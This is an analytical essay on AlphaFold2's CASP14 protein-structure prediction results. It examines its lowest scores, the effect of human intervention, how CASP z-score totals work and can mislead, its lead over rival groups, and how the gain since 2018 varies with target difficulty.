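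AlphaFold2's models guided the reanalysis that then supported them, so the argument risks being circular. But the original structure had already fitted the data worse than most predictions before the reanalysis began. AlphaFold2's models also agree better with a second kind of NMR measurement, which depends on the directions of bonds. For one type of backbone bond, the mismatch was 0.021 for the original structure and 0.013 for AlphaFold2's models, even though the experimenters had fitted their structure to these measurements and AlphaFold2 had not used them. The new structure fits the peaks slightly better than AlphaFold2's models do, so it is not just a copy of them. AlphaFold2's low score on T1029 was mostly due to an error in the experiment.

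Correcting it would raise one unit's score by about 42 points, to 89, and the mean across the 92 units by just under half a point. The overall median would stay at 92.4, because the corrected score would still be below it. The FM median would move up one place in the list of 23 scores.

T1027 is an enzyme that produces blue light in *Gaussia princeps*, a small sea creature, and parts of it move a great deal in solution. Before scoring it, CASP removed the parts that varied most between the NMR structures, as it did for T1029. Even so, AlphaFold2 scored only about 67 on the regions that Huang and colleagues compared. In the experimental structure, a helix from the start of the chain sits in a pocket in the protein's core, but in AlphaFold2's models a helix from the end of the chain sits there instead.

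The two arrangements cannot exist in the same molecule at once. The experimental structures fit the data better, with DP scores of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.58 for the best AlphaFold2 model. A few peaks fit only AlphaFold2's arrangement, so a small share of the molecules may adopt it at any moment, a possibility Jumper and colleagues also mention. Even if this hypothesis is right, AlphaFold2 predicted the less common arrangement and none of its five models showed the main one, so it seems fair to count T1027 as a prediction error.

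The lowest score among the parts of complexes was 50.47, for T1047s1. This protein is one of dozens of subunits in a structure at the base of a bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with. (Kryshtafovych and colleagues report 52 subunits, while Jumper and colleagues report 78.) AlphaFold2's prediction included the protein's very long sheet of parallel strands, but at the wrong angle to the rest of the protein and with the wrong curl. In the real assembly, part of each subunit fits into its neighbor, so a subunit's shape depends largely on its neighbors.

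Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that this was not a computational failure, because CASP did not tell the groups how the subunits fitted together. That is a good defence of AlphaFold2 as a program for single chains. But the model still got the protein's shape in the cell wrong, as they acknowledge, and it would have misled a biologist who relied on it. The same is probably true of the other two units, because T1047s2 belongs to the same flagellar structure and T1070 changes shape substantially when it forms its complex.

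Of the five worst scores, one mostly reflects a mistake in the experiment, one comes from a prediction error on a protein that moves, and three come from predicting a subunit without its neighbors.

### What human help added

AlphaFold2 competed as a human entry, so its scores might partly reflect the skill of the people running it. Jumper and colleagues tested this by comparing their submissions with the program's unaided output. They had submitted almost all predictions unchanged, and only three of their interventions made a significant difference.

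The first was on T1024, a protein that carries substances across a cell membrane by switching between two shapes. All five of AlphaFold2's initial models showed the same shape, so the team made it produce the other one too. This raised the best-of-five GDT_TS for the whole chain from 60.8 to 79.3. It had little effect on the official scores, because CASP scores the protein's two domains separately and AlphaFold2 had already predicted each well.

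The second was on T1064, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold2 depends on comparing a protein with related sequences, and the initial search found only 19. The team added five more, ran an experimental version of the program designed to give several different predictions, and mostly chose the models with the highest pLDDT. The first model scored 87.0.

The third and largest was on T1044, the viral enzyme that the organisers had released in nine pieces. Searching with each piece separately found few related sequences for some of them. Searching with the whole chain found more, but AlphaFold2 had trained on much shorter stretches of protein, and when it predicted the whole 2,180-residue chain, parts of the model came out unfolded. The team therefore searched with the whole chain, cut the search results down to single pieces and predicted each piece. They then used several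 of these predictions as templates for predicting the whole chain, and cut their submissions out of the resulting model.

| Unit | Original system, piece alone | Original system, whole chain | Submitted | Final system, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1033 | 44.0 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| T1040 | 55.0 | 30.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| T1042 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| T1043 | 16.6 | 53.2 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
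| Average of all nine | 67.4 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

The manual changes raised the score of AlphaFold2's first models by an average of 1.14 points over all the units in CASP14, compared with the automatic system as it stood when each target came out. The baseline for T1044 in this average seems to be the whole-chain run. Compared with that run, the nine pieces gained 78.5 points in total, or 0.85 per unit over 92 units. Compared with the run on separate pieces, they gained 162 points, or 1.76 per unit, which is more than the published average for all the changes together. An unattended program would presumably have predicted each piece as it arrived, and against that baseline human help added about two points to the average.

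By the end of the round, most of that help had become unnecessary. The team had retrained AlphaFold2 on stretches of 384 residues instead of 256, which stopped the long chain from coming apart. They then ran this final system on every target without intervention. The submitted first models scored higher than the final system's by an average of only 0.01 points. When the best of five models was compared instead, the submissions led by 0.35 points. The 0.01 difference is small partly because gains and losses cancelled out. The final system did better on T1044 by almost 10 points in total, so it must have lost about as much on other targets.

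The team developed the fix while working on T1044, so the rerun was not a new blind test. But they developed it before they could see the experimental structure, and training on longer stretches is a general change, not one tailored to a single protein. The result is therefore good evidence that the program could reach this accuracy without expert intervention.

The manual changes had almost no effect on the headline median of 92.4. T1064 and eight of the nine pieces of T1044 scored below it even with the changes, and the ninth piece, T1035, scored above it in every run. The FM median is more sensitive to the changes. In the original whole-chain run, T1031 and T1033 scored 86.6 and 85.7, just under the class median of 87.0, and the manual changes lifted both just over it.

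## The margin over the other groups

The size of AlphaFold2's lead in CASP14 depends on what it is compared with. The second-ranked group was BAKER, an expert entry from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The lead over BAKER is larger than the lead over the best model from any other group on each target, because a different group can supply that model each time. The lead over the typical entrant is much larger.

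For example, on T1033, one of the nine pieces of the viral enzyme T1044, AlphaFold2 scored a GDT_TS of 87.7. According to Kinch and colleagues, the best first model from any other group, BAKER's, scored 75.5, and the average server scored 33.1. AlphaFold2 therefore led BAKER by about 12 points and the average server by about 55.

CASP's official ranking sums z-scores, which compare each group with the average entrant. The totals, 244.0 for AlphaFold2 and 90.8 for BAKER, were the most widely shared numbers of the round, but they are easy to misread.

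### How CASP adds up z-scores

A z-score is how many standard deviations a score is above or below the average. For each evaluation unit, CASP calculates a z-score from the GDT_TS of each group's first model, then adds up each group's z-scores over all units. A few extra steps limit the effect of very bad models.

Suppose ten groups predict one unit. One group scores 75, another scores 60, seven score 45, and the tenth, whose program has failed, scores 0. The average is 45 and the standard deviation is 17.7, so the leader's z-score is 1.69 and the failed model's is −2.54.

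CASP then removes every model with a z-score below −2 and recalculates the average and standard deviation from the rest. In the example, this removes only the failed model. The other nine have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the leader's z-score rises to 2.5. Without this step, one failed model would make the differences between the others look small.

The group's total still includes a z-score for the failed model. That score, measured against the new average, would be −5, but CASP raises any z-score below a fixed floor to that floor. It publishes one set of totals with a floor of −2 and another with a floor of 0.

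| GDT_TS | Groups | First z-score | Recalculated | Floor of −2 | Floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1.69 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 7 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.54 | −5.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Over the 92 units open to all groups, AlphaFold2's z-scores add up to 244.0, or 2.65 per unit. BAKER's add up to 90.8, or 0.99 per unit, with the floor at −2, and to 92.1 with the floor at 0. Sources cite both totals for BAKER. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, for example, gives 92.1.

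Jumper and colleagues give totals of 244.0 and 90.8 but print the threshold as ">2.0", which would mean that only z-scores above 2 counted. The two totals match the column that CASP labels ">-2.0", so the paper's threshold is missing a minus sign.

AlphaFold2's total is the same whether the floor is −2 or 0, so it was never below average on any of the 92 units, even those where it failed. On T1047s1, the flagellar subunit, its first model scored only 50.5, but the top 20 averaged 33.9. In CASP's table for 2018, the first AlphaFold's total rises from 120.4 to 128.1 when the floor moves from −2 to 0, so it must have been below average on some units.

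Totals also depend on how many units a group attempted, because each skipped unit appears to score −2, the floor. An entry called Elofsson averaged 0.26 on the 58 units it predicted, which should give a total of about 15, but CASP lists it at −52.8. The difference is 68 points, or two for each of the 34 missing units. Partly for this reason, *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021), the official assessment of high-accuracy models, ranked groups by their median instead. Skipped units don't affect the comparison between AlphaFold2 and BAKER, since both predicted all 92.

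### Why 244 against 91 does not mean 2.7 times as accurate

AlphaFold2's total is 2.7 times BAKER's, but this ratio overstates the difference in accuracy because a z-score of zero means average accuracy. In the ten-group example, the leader's z-score is 2.5 times the runner-up's, but its GDT_TS of 75 is only 1.25 times the runner-up's 60. The ratio between the real groups is also smaller by TM-score, another measure of overall similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, reports average TM-scores over 87 CASP14 targets of 0.91 for AlphaFold2 and 0.74 for BAKER, a ratio of 1.23.

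A z-score also depends on how widely the other groups' scores are spread. Suppose the seven middling groups had scored 30, 40, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 55 instead of 45 each. The average and the leader's lead over it would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 12.5, and the leader's z-score would fall from 2.5 to 2.0. In CASP14 many groups started from the same public server models, which tends to bunch scores together and may have raised AlphaFold2's z-scores somewhat.

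For the same reasons, totals from different rounds are not comparable. The rise from AlphaFold's winning total of 120.4 at CASP13 to AlphaFold2's 244.0 does not show that performance doubled, because the 2018 total covers 104 units instead of 92 and measures AlphaFold against a different set of competitors.

The next round shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The highest total in CASP's table for 2022 is 84.2, lower than BAKER's losing total in 2020, yet most of the best groups in 2022 used AlphaFold2 in some form, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023). NBIS-AF2-standard, an entry that CASP's book of abstracts lists under the Elofsson group's work with AlphaFold2, averaged a z-score of 0.18, whereas AlphaFold2 had averaged 2.65 two years earlier. The targets were different and DeepMind was not running the program, but the main change was that so many competitors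 now had it too.

Z-scores are more useful for comparing gaps within a round. In 2018, AlphaFold led the second-placed group, Zhang, by 0.12 standard deviations per unit. In 2020, AlphaFold2 led second-placed BAKER by 1.67, while BAKER led the third-placed entry, from the same laboratory, by 0.02. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the top groups are often "neck and neck", so a gap like AlphaFold2's was very unusual.

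The assessors' own rankings give slightly smaller gaps. For the 38 units in the two hardest classes, Kinch and colleagues combined GDT_TS with another measure of the fold and a check that the models were physically realistic. AlphaFold2 averaged 2.51 and BAKER 1.02. Pereira and colleagues combined several stricter measures over all classes and found medians of 2.2 for AlphaFold2 and 1.01 for BAKER. AlphaFold2's lead was therefore between 1.2 and 1.7 standard deviations, depending on the formula.

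### The lead in points on the hardest units

The margin is easier to interpret in GDT_TS points. On the 38 hardest units, AlphaFold2's first models averaged 84.6. For each unit, Kinch and colleagues also took the best first model from any other group, and these averaged 66.5, which is 18.1 points lower.

No single group achieved that 66.5, so AlphaFold2's lead over any one group must have been larger than 18.1 points. The 66.5 comes from picking the best of more than a hundred entries for each target after seeing the experimental structure, which a biologist looking for a prediction could not do. On T1064, the coronavirus protein, the best of the other first models came from a group called xianmingpan, which averaged 1.23 standard deviations below the field over the whole round. Nobody would have had reason to choose its model in advance.

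In MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), John Jumper, who headed DeepMind's team, put its lead over the next best group at 25 points on the hardest proteins, compared with about six in 2018. If he was referring to the free-modelling median of 87.0 that DeepMind (2020) announced, the next group's median was about 62. His figure probably covers only the 23 FM units and not the 15 somewhat easier FM/TBM ones, so the choice of rival may not explain all of the difference between 25 points and 18.1.

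The lead varied enormously from one unit to another, as these first models show.

| Unit | AlphaFold2 | Rival | Rival's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1064 | 87.0 | xianmingpan | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| T1049 | 93.1 | tFold-IDT | 71.3 | 21.8 |
| T1033 | 87.7 | BAKER | 75.5 | 12.2 |
| T1094-D2 | About 90 | FEIG-R2 | 89.0 | About 1 |

On T1064, xianmingpan's model got most of the fold roughly right but misplaced the strand at the start of the chain. AlphaFold2's errors were mostly in flexible parts or where two copies of the protein touch in the crystal. Kinch and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold2's model was close to the best possible without information about the crystal. Some of the 44-point lead may come from human help, since T1064 was one of the targets where DeepMind's team intervened.

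T1049 is more typical. The rival model, from one of Tencent's servers, has the right fold, but AlphaFold2's also has most of the side chains in the right place. On T1094-D2, part of a viral enzyme, AlphaFold2 had almost no lead. The FEIG-R2 group refined a model from the public Zhang-Server, raising its score from 78.3 to 89.0.

On about 40% of the 38 units, another group's first model came within 15% of AlphaFold2's score (at least 76.5 where AlphaFold2 scored 90, for example). AlphaFold2's lead on these 15 or so units was at most 15 points, so its lead on the other 23 must have averaged at least 20 points for the average over all 38 to be 18.1.

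On most units, other groups found the right fold and AlphaFold2's advantage was in the details. Kinch and colleagues used a GDT_TS of about 50 as the threshold for a correct fold, and found that at least one other group reached it on 81% of the units. BAKER alone reached it on 74%, and QUARK, the best server, on 63%. That leaves about seven units on which no other group's first model had the right fold.

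Lupas and colleagues describe a wider gap, writing that AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets while the best models from other groups scored below 60. But their chart is ordered by how well the other groups did, so its "hardest" targets are the ones on which those groups did worst. This is a fair way to show where AlphaFold2 helped most, but it gives a larger gap than the average over the two hardest classes.

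The extra accuracy could determine whether a model was useful. On T1100, the membrane protein from Lupas's laboratory, AlphaFold2 scored about 80 and the next best groups about 55. The other models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be good starting points for solving the structure from the X-ray data.

### Where other groups did better

Other groups occasionally beat AlphaFold2. Published counts of these cases range from two to nine, mostly because the counts cover different units.

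| Source | Published count | Units AlphaFold2 lost |
|---|---|---|
| *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* | Best on 88 of 97 | 5 |
| Pereira and colleagues | Best on 89 of 97 | 4 |
| Kryshtafovych and colleagues | Another group higher on 4 | 4 |
| Kinch and colleagues | Not first on 2 of the 38 hardest | 2 |

AlphaFold2 lost four or five times, leaving out the four server-only units. A count out of 97 includes those units and so appears to give eight or nine defeats. The remaining difference of one could come from the choice of accuracy measure, or from comparing first models in one count and best models in another.

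Kinch and colleagues cover only the two hardest classes, so the two defeats they report for AlphaFold2 should be among the four or five overall. The other two or three would then be among the 54 template-based units. If so, AlphaFold2 had the best model for about 95% of the units it entered, with a similar share for hard and easy units. Lupas and colleagues report that in 2018 AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of its targets.

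The two hard units on which another group beat AlphaFold2 were T1029 and T1047s2-D3, which the assessment misprints as T0147s2-D3. AlphaFold2's scores on both are among its five lowest. On T1029, the best first model came from a server run by the Kihara laboratory and scored only 45.8. AlphaFold2 came third. It would probably no longer lose on T1029 if its model were rescored against the corrected experimental structure, although the other groups' models would need new scores too.

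T1047s2-D3 is part of the flagellar assembly, and its experimental structure was unfinished. Pereira and colleagues found at least ten residues with unlikely backbone shapes, and the final published structure corrects at least one of them. But these errors are small and local, and GDT_TS is not very sensitive to such errors, so they are unlikely to explain a score below 70. This looks like a real defeat for AlphaFold2.

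### How far the other groups had come since 2018

The other groups also improved after CASP13, which kept AlphaFold2's lead from being even larger. In CASP13, held in 2018, the best models from all groups, including DeepMind, averaged 62 on hard targets. Kinch and colleagues compare this with the 66.5 that the other groups reached in CASP14. That gain of 4.5 points came without DeepMind's models and on a harder set of targets. It was about a fifth of the 22.6-point difference between the 2018 average and AlphaFold2's 84.6.

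These averages combine the best models of many groups. For a single group, Pereira and colleagues conclude that BAKER was more accurate in 2020 than AlphaFold had been in 2018. Nobody entered the 2018 program in CASP14, so they could not test this directly and instead plotted the accuracy of the best model for each target against the target's difficulty. Without AlphaFold2, the best CASP14 models were still somewhat better than the best CASP13 models at similar difficulty, and most of these CASP14 models came from Baker's laboratory. The improvement was in the backbone, not the side chains.

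Jumper's figures give a rough check. If BAKER was the team 25 points behind AlphaFold2, its free-modelling median was about 62, slightly above AlphaFold's 58.9 in 2018, but the CASP14 targets were harder.

Automatic servers had also improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that servers in CASP14 performed about as well as the best of all groups in CASP13. On hard units, the best server models averaged 61 in 2020, compared with 62 for the best models of any kind in 2018. Some of the servers were open to the public, which made the advance more widely available.

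Baker's laboratory entered its Robetta server in CASP14 with the same method as in CASP13, so the server can be used to compare the competition in the two years. It seems to have competed in CASP13 under the name BAKER-ROSETTASERVER. Its average z-score fell from 0.40 in CASP's table for 2018, comfortably above average, to −0.47 in the table for 2020, well below average. The targets changed too, and Robetta skipped nine of the 92 units, but most of the fall probably reflects better competition.

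Some of that improvement came from DeepMind. AlQuraishi recalls that its two talks at CASP13 gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce AlphaFold's results right away. MIT Technology Review reports that Baker's new program, trRosetta, used some of DeepMind's ideas from 2018, although Baker called it a "very distant second". Without DeepMind, the field would therefore probably have been below BAKER's score in 2020, and AlphaFold2's lead over that level would be larger than its lead over BAKER.

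## The gain on hard and easy targets

Most of the jump came on hard targets. For proteins with a close relative of known structure, the best models of 2018 already had a GDT_TS of about 90, and the best models of 2020 scored only about five points higher. For the hardest targets, the best models went from just above 60 to about 85.

### CASP's chart of accuracy against difficulty

These figures come from a chart that CASP's organisers redraw after every round. Each point is one evaluation unit. Its height is the GDT_TS of the best model any group submitted for it, and its horizontal position is the unit's difficulty, with the easiest on the left. The organisers fit a line through each round's points.

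Difficulty here depends on how closely a target resembles proteins of known structure. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* (Croll, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual calculation for template-based units, a weighted sum of how much of the target the best template covers and how many residues are identical in the two sequences. Unlike the four difficulty classes, this measure does not depend on how well servers did.

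| End of the chart | CASP13 line | CASP14 line | Gain in points | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest targets | About 90 | About 95 | About 5 | About 50% |
| Hardest targets | Just above 60 | About 85 | Just under 25 | About 60% |

The CASP14 line is straight. The CASP13 line falls as targets get harder and then levels off above 60, whereas the lines for earlier rounds keep falling.

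The gain in points was about five times as large at the hard end as at the easy end. As a share of the remaining error, the two gains were much closer, because the easy targets had only about ten points left to gain. The difference in points still matters in practice. A model that improves from 60 to 85 gets most of the details right and not just the fold, whereas a model that scored 90 was already good enough for most purposes.

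Both lines show the best models from the whole field. The 2018 line fairly represents several groups. In their overview of that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues also averaged the six best groups on each target and found a similar but weaker trend. The 2020 line mostly reflects AlphaFold2. The assessors' conference slides (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*) report that AlphaFold2's lead grew with the difficulty of the target. The assessors found the same pattern when they tested how useful the models would be for solving crystal structures from X-ray data.

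### Why easy targets left little room

For an easy target, a program only has to adjust the template where it differs from the target, often in loops. Croll and colleagues found that the best models of TBM-easy units in 2018 still came from modifying a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw no apparent improvement on the easiest targets over the three rounds from 2014 to 2018.

Errors in the experiments also limit the score. The lines for earlier rounds started at about 90, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues, in their overview of CASP14, take this as roughly the highest score to expect. But the CASP14 line starts at about 95, and many TBM-easy units scored higher, so the limit must be above 95, at least for proteins with good experimental data. Some of the shortfall that looked like experimental error in 2018 was therefore probably modelling error.

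### Results by difficulty class

Kryshtafovych and colleagues also break down the CASP14 results by class, again using the best model from any group. No TBM-easy unit scored below 90. About 30% of the FM units scored above 90, and 75% scored at least 80. Across all 96 units, about two thirds scored above 90.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the two classes in between, TBM-hard and FM/TBM. Two thirds of 96 units is 64. Subtracting the 27 TBM-easy units and about seven FM units leaves about 30 of the 46 units in the two middle classes.

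| Class | Units | Share with a best model of about 90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | 27 | All |
| TBM-hard and FM/TBM | 46 | About 65% |
| FM | 23 | About 30% |

The table exaggerates the difference between the classes, because many FM units scored in the 80s and just missed the threshold. AlphaFold2's first models averaged 88.0 over the 92 units open to all groups and 84.6 over the 38 units in the two hardest classes, so they must have averaged 90.4 over the 54 template-based units, less than six points higher than on the difficult ones. Pereira and colleagues accordingly assessed all of CASP14's targets as "high-accuracy" targets, a category that CASP had previously kept for template-based ones.

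Some template-based units were hard for most groups. *Cryo-EM targets in CASP14* counts the models that scored above 70 for each unit whose structure came from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which reconstructs a protein from images of many frozen copies. Eight of the single units were template-based, and on five of them, no more than five models scored above 70, which is as many as one group may submit. On one of the five, T1095, only two did. By contrast, 83 models scored above 70 on T1094-D2, which is classed as hard. The models that scored above 70 on the five template-based units probably came from AlphaFold2. If so, some of its largest leads were on units outside the two hardest classes.

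A target can also be hard because it is large. In 2018, the only models of difficult units that came close to atomic accuracy were of small proteins, with 41 to 154 residues. Kinch and colleagues assessed the 38 difficult units of 2020 and found no correlation between size and AlphaFold2's accuracy. AlphaFold2 scored 80 or more on 12 of the 15 units with more than 150 residues.

Targets with few related sequences also used to be hard. Prediction programs line up the sequences of related proteins and look for positions that tend to change together, since the residues at those positions are often in contact. With few sequences, this signal is weak. In 2016 and 2018, the best models of FM units were less accurate when there were fewer related sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no such decline in 2020. In tests on a much larger set of proteins, DeepMind still found lower accuracy when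 fewer than about 30 sequences were available, though even then few of the models were very poor.

### Comparing models with the best template

Another way to measure the gain on hard targets is by how much a model improved on the closest structure already in the public database, as Kinch and colleagues did for the 38 difficult units. They used LGA_S, a similarity score from 0 to 100 that matches proteins' shapes without regard to which residue corresponds to which, so it can compare proteins with different sequences.

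AlphaFold2's first models beat the best template on all 38 units and improved on its score by over 145% on average. The best models from the rest of the field beat the template on 35 units, with an average improvement of about 95%. Servers alone beat it on 34 units. This was a large change from the early rounds of CASP, when many attempts to improve on a template made it worse, as Croll and colleagues recall.

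The comparison is stricter than it may seem, because the assessors chose the best template using the target's real structure, which predictors did not have. The best template was often a set of helices and strands from an unrelated protein that happened to have a similar arrangement. The templates that groups could find were usually worse.

The percentages are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how poor the template was. The best template for T1037, a piece of the viral enzyme T1044, scored only 15.3. AlphaFold2's model scored 92.7, an improvement of more than 500%. The template for T1038-D2, part of a plant virus protein, scored 74.8, so even a perfect model could have improved on it by only 34%. A few units with very poor templates therefore raise the average a lot.

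At least one of the published percentages also does not match the scores. The largest improvement by another group was on T1096-D1, where a model from FEIG-R2 scored 83.4 against 20.8 for the template. That is a 301% improvement, but the assessment gives it as 358%.

The two averages still agree well with the GDT_TS results. An improvement of 145% means 2.45 times the template's score, and 95% means 1.95 times, a ratio of 1.26. On the same units, AlphaFold2's average GDT_TS of 84.6 is 1.27 times the 66.5 that the best of the other groups reached. The rest of the field achieved about two thirds of AlphaFold2's improvement over templates (95% against 145%).

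### Distant relatives among the difficult units

Similar structures were already known for most of the 38 difficult units. According to Kinch and colleagues, 48% had a distant relative of known structure, 26% resembled a known structure without any sign of common ancestry, and the remaining 26% had new folds. If AlphaFold2 had simply been better at finding and using distant relatives, its gain on these units would be weaker evidence of its ability to predict a structure without a template.

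The evidence suggests that the relatives did not help much. Many had changed so much that they were poor guides to the target's shape. In their paper on target classification, Kinch and colleagues report that the closest match for T1041, another piece of the viral enzyme, was a true relative from a fungus, but its LGA_S was only 25. The match for T1096-D1 was also a true relative, and it scored 21. Both viral proteins had long extra helices that the relatives lacked.

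AlphaFold2 also did well on some units with no known structural relative. Its first model of T1065s2, which has a new fold, had a GDT_TS of 98.5. Its model of T1037, which also has a new fold and is 404 residues long, scored 92.7 by LGA_S. These cases show that AlphaFold2 could reach very high accuracy without a known structure of the same shape, but it did not always do so. It scored much lower on T1040, another new fold.

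Other groups also sometimes found the right fold without a related structure to copy. They found the right fold for 81% of the difficult units, but only 48% of the units had a related structure, so they predicted at least 33% of them correctly without one.

Distant relatives probably account for little of the gain since 2018. They would inflate the estimated jump only if they were more useful in 2020 than in 2018, and the 2018 hard targets sometimes had similar structures in the database too, so the baseline already includes some of this help. The relatives are still a good reason not to describe all 38 units as predictions from sequence alone.

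### Poorer experiments on harder targets

The experiments on hard targets were less precise than those on easy ones. For X-ray and cryo-EM structures, the usual measure of precision is resolution, roughly the size of the smallest detail visible in the data, so a lower number is better. About 90% of the TBM-easy structures came from higher-resolution X-ray data, while most of the FM structures came from low-resolution X-ray data, cryo-EM or NMR. Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that proteins from well-studied families, which have more templates, tend to give better X-ray data.

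The best models agreed less well with the less precise experimental structures. The organisers could not tell how much of the remaining difference between easy and hard targets came from AlphaFold2 and how much from the experiments, because difficulty and data quality varied together.

A table of side-chain accuracy in the assessment by Kinch and colleagues offers a partial way to separate them. It gives the GDT_TS of AlphaFold2's first models for seven difficult units with X-ray structures at a resolution of about 2 Å or better.

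| Unit | Class | Resolution | AlphaFold2's GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1065s2 | FM/TBM | 1.59 Å | 98.5 |
| T1046s1 | FM/TBM | 1.65 Å | 97.2 |
| T1082 | FM/TBM | 1.52 Å | 95.3 |
| T1049 | FM | 1.75 Å | 93.1 |
| T1074 | FM | 1.50 Å | 89.8 |
| T1090 | FM | 1.77 Å | 89.0 |
| T1064 | FM | 2.04 Å | 87.0 |

The seven scores average 92.8, compared with 82.7 for the other 31 difficult units. This average is also slightly higher than AlphaFold2's 90.4 on template-based units. AlphaFold2 seems to do no worse on hard targets when the experimental data are good.

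However, the sample has only seven units, and three of them belong to the borderline class. The four FM units average 89.7. Rigid proteins also tend to form better crystals and may be easier to predict, so better experiments may not be the only reason for the high scores. The result is consistent with experimental error having lowered AlphaFold2's scores on hard targets, but it does not prove it.

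Some of the disagreement comes from the crystal, where neighbouring molecules can push parts of a protein out of their usual positions. Daniel Rigden, who assessed attempts to refine models in CASP14, looked at seven targets where small regions of the best models differed from the experiment. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. In such places, the models may be closer to the protein's natural shape than the crystal structure is.

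Experimental error makes the jump look smaller because it lowers the score of an accurate model more than that of a poor one. Suppose an experimental structure puts a tenth of the residues far from their true positions. A perfect model would score 90 instead of 100. A model with half its residues exactly right and the rest far off would typically drop only from 50 to 45, because it had already missed half of the affected residues. The measured gap between the two would shrink from 50 points to 45.

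For the NMR target T1029, for example, the corrected structure from Huang and colleagues added about 42 points to AlphaFold2's score. This correction alone would raise AlphaFold2's average on the 38 difficult units from 84.6 to about 85.7. The other groups' best models might gain as well, but probably by less.

### Changes in the targets since 2018

The change of targets from round to round was a small problem for hard targets in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the average difficulty of FM units had barely changed over the previous three rounds. The problem was larger in 2020. Kryshtafovych told the CASP14 conference that the new targets were harder than those of earlier rounds, judging by template coverage and sequence similarity.

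The number of units in each class also changed. The 2018 figures below come from Croll and colleagues and from Abriata and Dal Peraro, in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*. These figures leave out a few units outside the four classes.

| Class | CASP13 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | 40 (38%) | 27 (28%) |
| TBM-hard | 21 (20%) | 31 (32%) |
| FM/TBM | 13 (12%) | 15 (16%) |
| FM | 32 (30%) | 23 (24%) |

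The smaller share of TBM-easy units would lower the overall average of most methods. An imaginary program that scores 90 on TBM-easy units and 65 on all others would average 74.4 with the 2018 mix and 72.0 with the 2020 mix, a drop of 2.4 points. Comparing overall averages between the two rounds would therefore understate the jump by perhaps two or three points.

Among the hard units alone, however, the class counts suggest that the 2020 set was easier. FM/TBM units, which are somewhat easier than FM units, made up 29% of the two hardest classes in 2018 and 39% in 2020. If FM/TBM units had scored 15 points higher than FM units in 2018, using the 2020 mix would raise the 2018 average from 62 to 63.6. AlphaFold2's gain over the best models of 2018 would then be 21.0 points instead of 22.6. Other changes in the targets may cancel this small correction, since the 2020 set contained many fast-changing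 viral proteins.

The organisers' difficulty measure may also have overstated the difficulty of some 2020 targets, because it relies on public sequence databases. Many groups searched larger collections that included DNA sequenced directly from the environment, which may have held more relatives of those targets. This probably had little effect on the hard end of the chart, since Kinch and colleagues report that a later check found few additional relatives for targets where the public search had found almost none.

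The way assessors divide proteins can hide progress. Croll and colleagues point out that assessors are more likely to keep two parts of a protein together once some group has predicted the angle between them, so evaluation units tend to become larger and harder as methods improve. Assessors can also exaggerate progress by accident. In 2018 they failed to split T0999-D2, which changes shape when it binds another molecule, and its scores depended mainly on which of the two shapes a group had used as a template. This lowered the 2018 results slightly, but T0999-D2 was one template-based unit out of more than a hundred and does not affect the gain measured on hard targets.

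## Converting the jump into years of earlier progress

A gain of 28 points is hard to judge without knowing how fast scores usually rise. One way to put it in context is to ask how long the field would have needed to make the same gain at its earlier pace:

years of progress = gain in score / earlier gain per year

Two years passed between CASP13 and CASP14, so a program that only kept up with the earlier pace would have made two years of progress. Anything beyond that is its lead over the trend:

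lead over trend = years of progress − 2

For example, if scores had been rising by 3 points a year and then rose by 24 points in one two-year round, that round would contain eight years of progress at the earlier rate and put scores six years ahead of the trend.

AlphaFold2 gained between about 19 and 28 points on hard targets, depending on which published scores one compares. Estimates of the earlier rate of progress vary far more, from roughly zero to 10 points a year, so the number of years the gain represents depends mostly on the choice of baseline. It can be as low as two and a half years, and on some baselines it has no upper limit.

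### Progress before 2018

Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe rapid improvement in the early rounds, from a very low start. After the second round, in 1996, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and Lupas and colleagues recall an assessor joking that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". According to CASP's website, the first reasonably accurate model built without a template probably came in the fourth round, in 2000. Most of the improvement in those years was on targets of intermediate difficulty, because better search programs could find more distant relatives to use as templates.

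Progress then almost stopped. Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from CASP5 in 2002 to CASP12 in 2016. Mohammed AlQuraishi puts its end slightly earlier. His blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written just after the 2018 conference, describes about ten flat years before CASP10 in 2012 and the first signs of progress at CASP11 in 2014. Lupas's team looked at the best models from any group on all targets, while AlQuraishi looked at the top groups' average scores on free-modelling (FM) targets. Both accounts describe very little progress between 2002 and 2012.

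CASP reports steady progress on FM targets during the standstill, mainly for small proteins of up to 120 residues. In 2014 a group also built an accurate model of a 256-residue protein with a new fold, the first at that size. The underlying rate of progress was therefore probably a little above zero even when the overall scores were flat.

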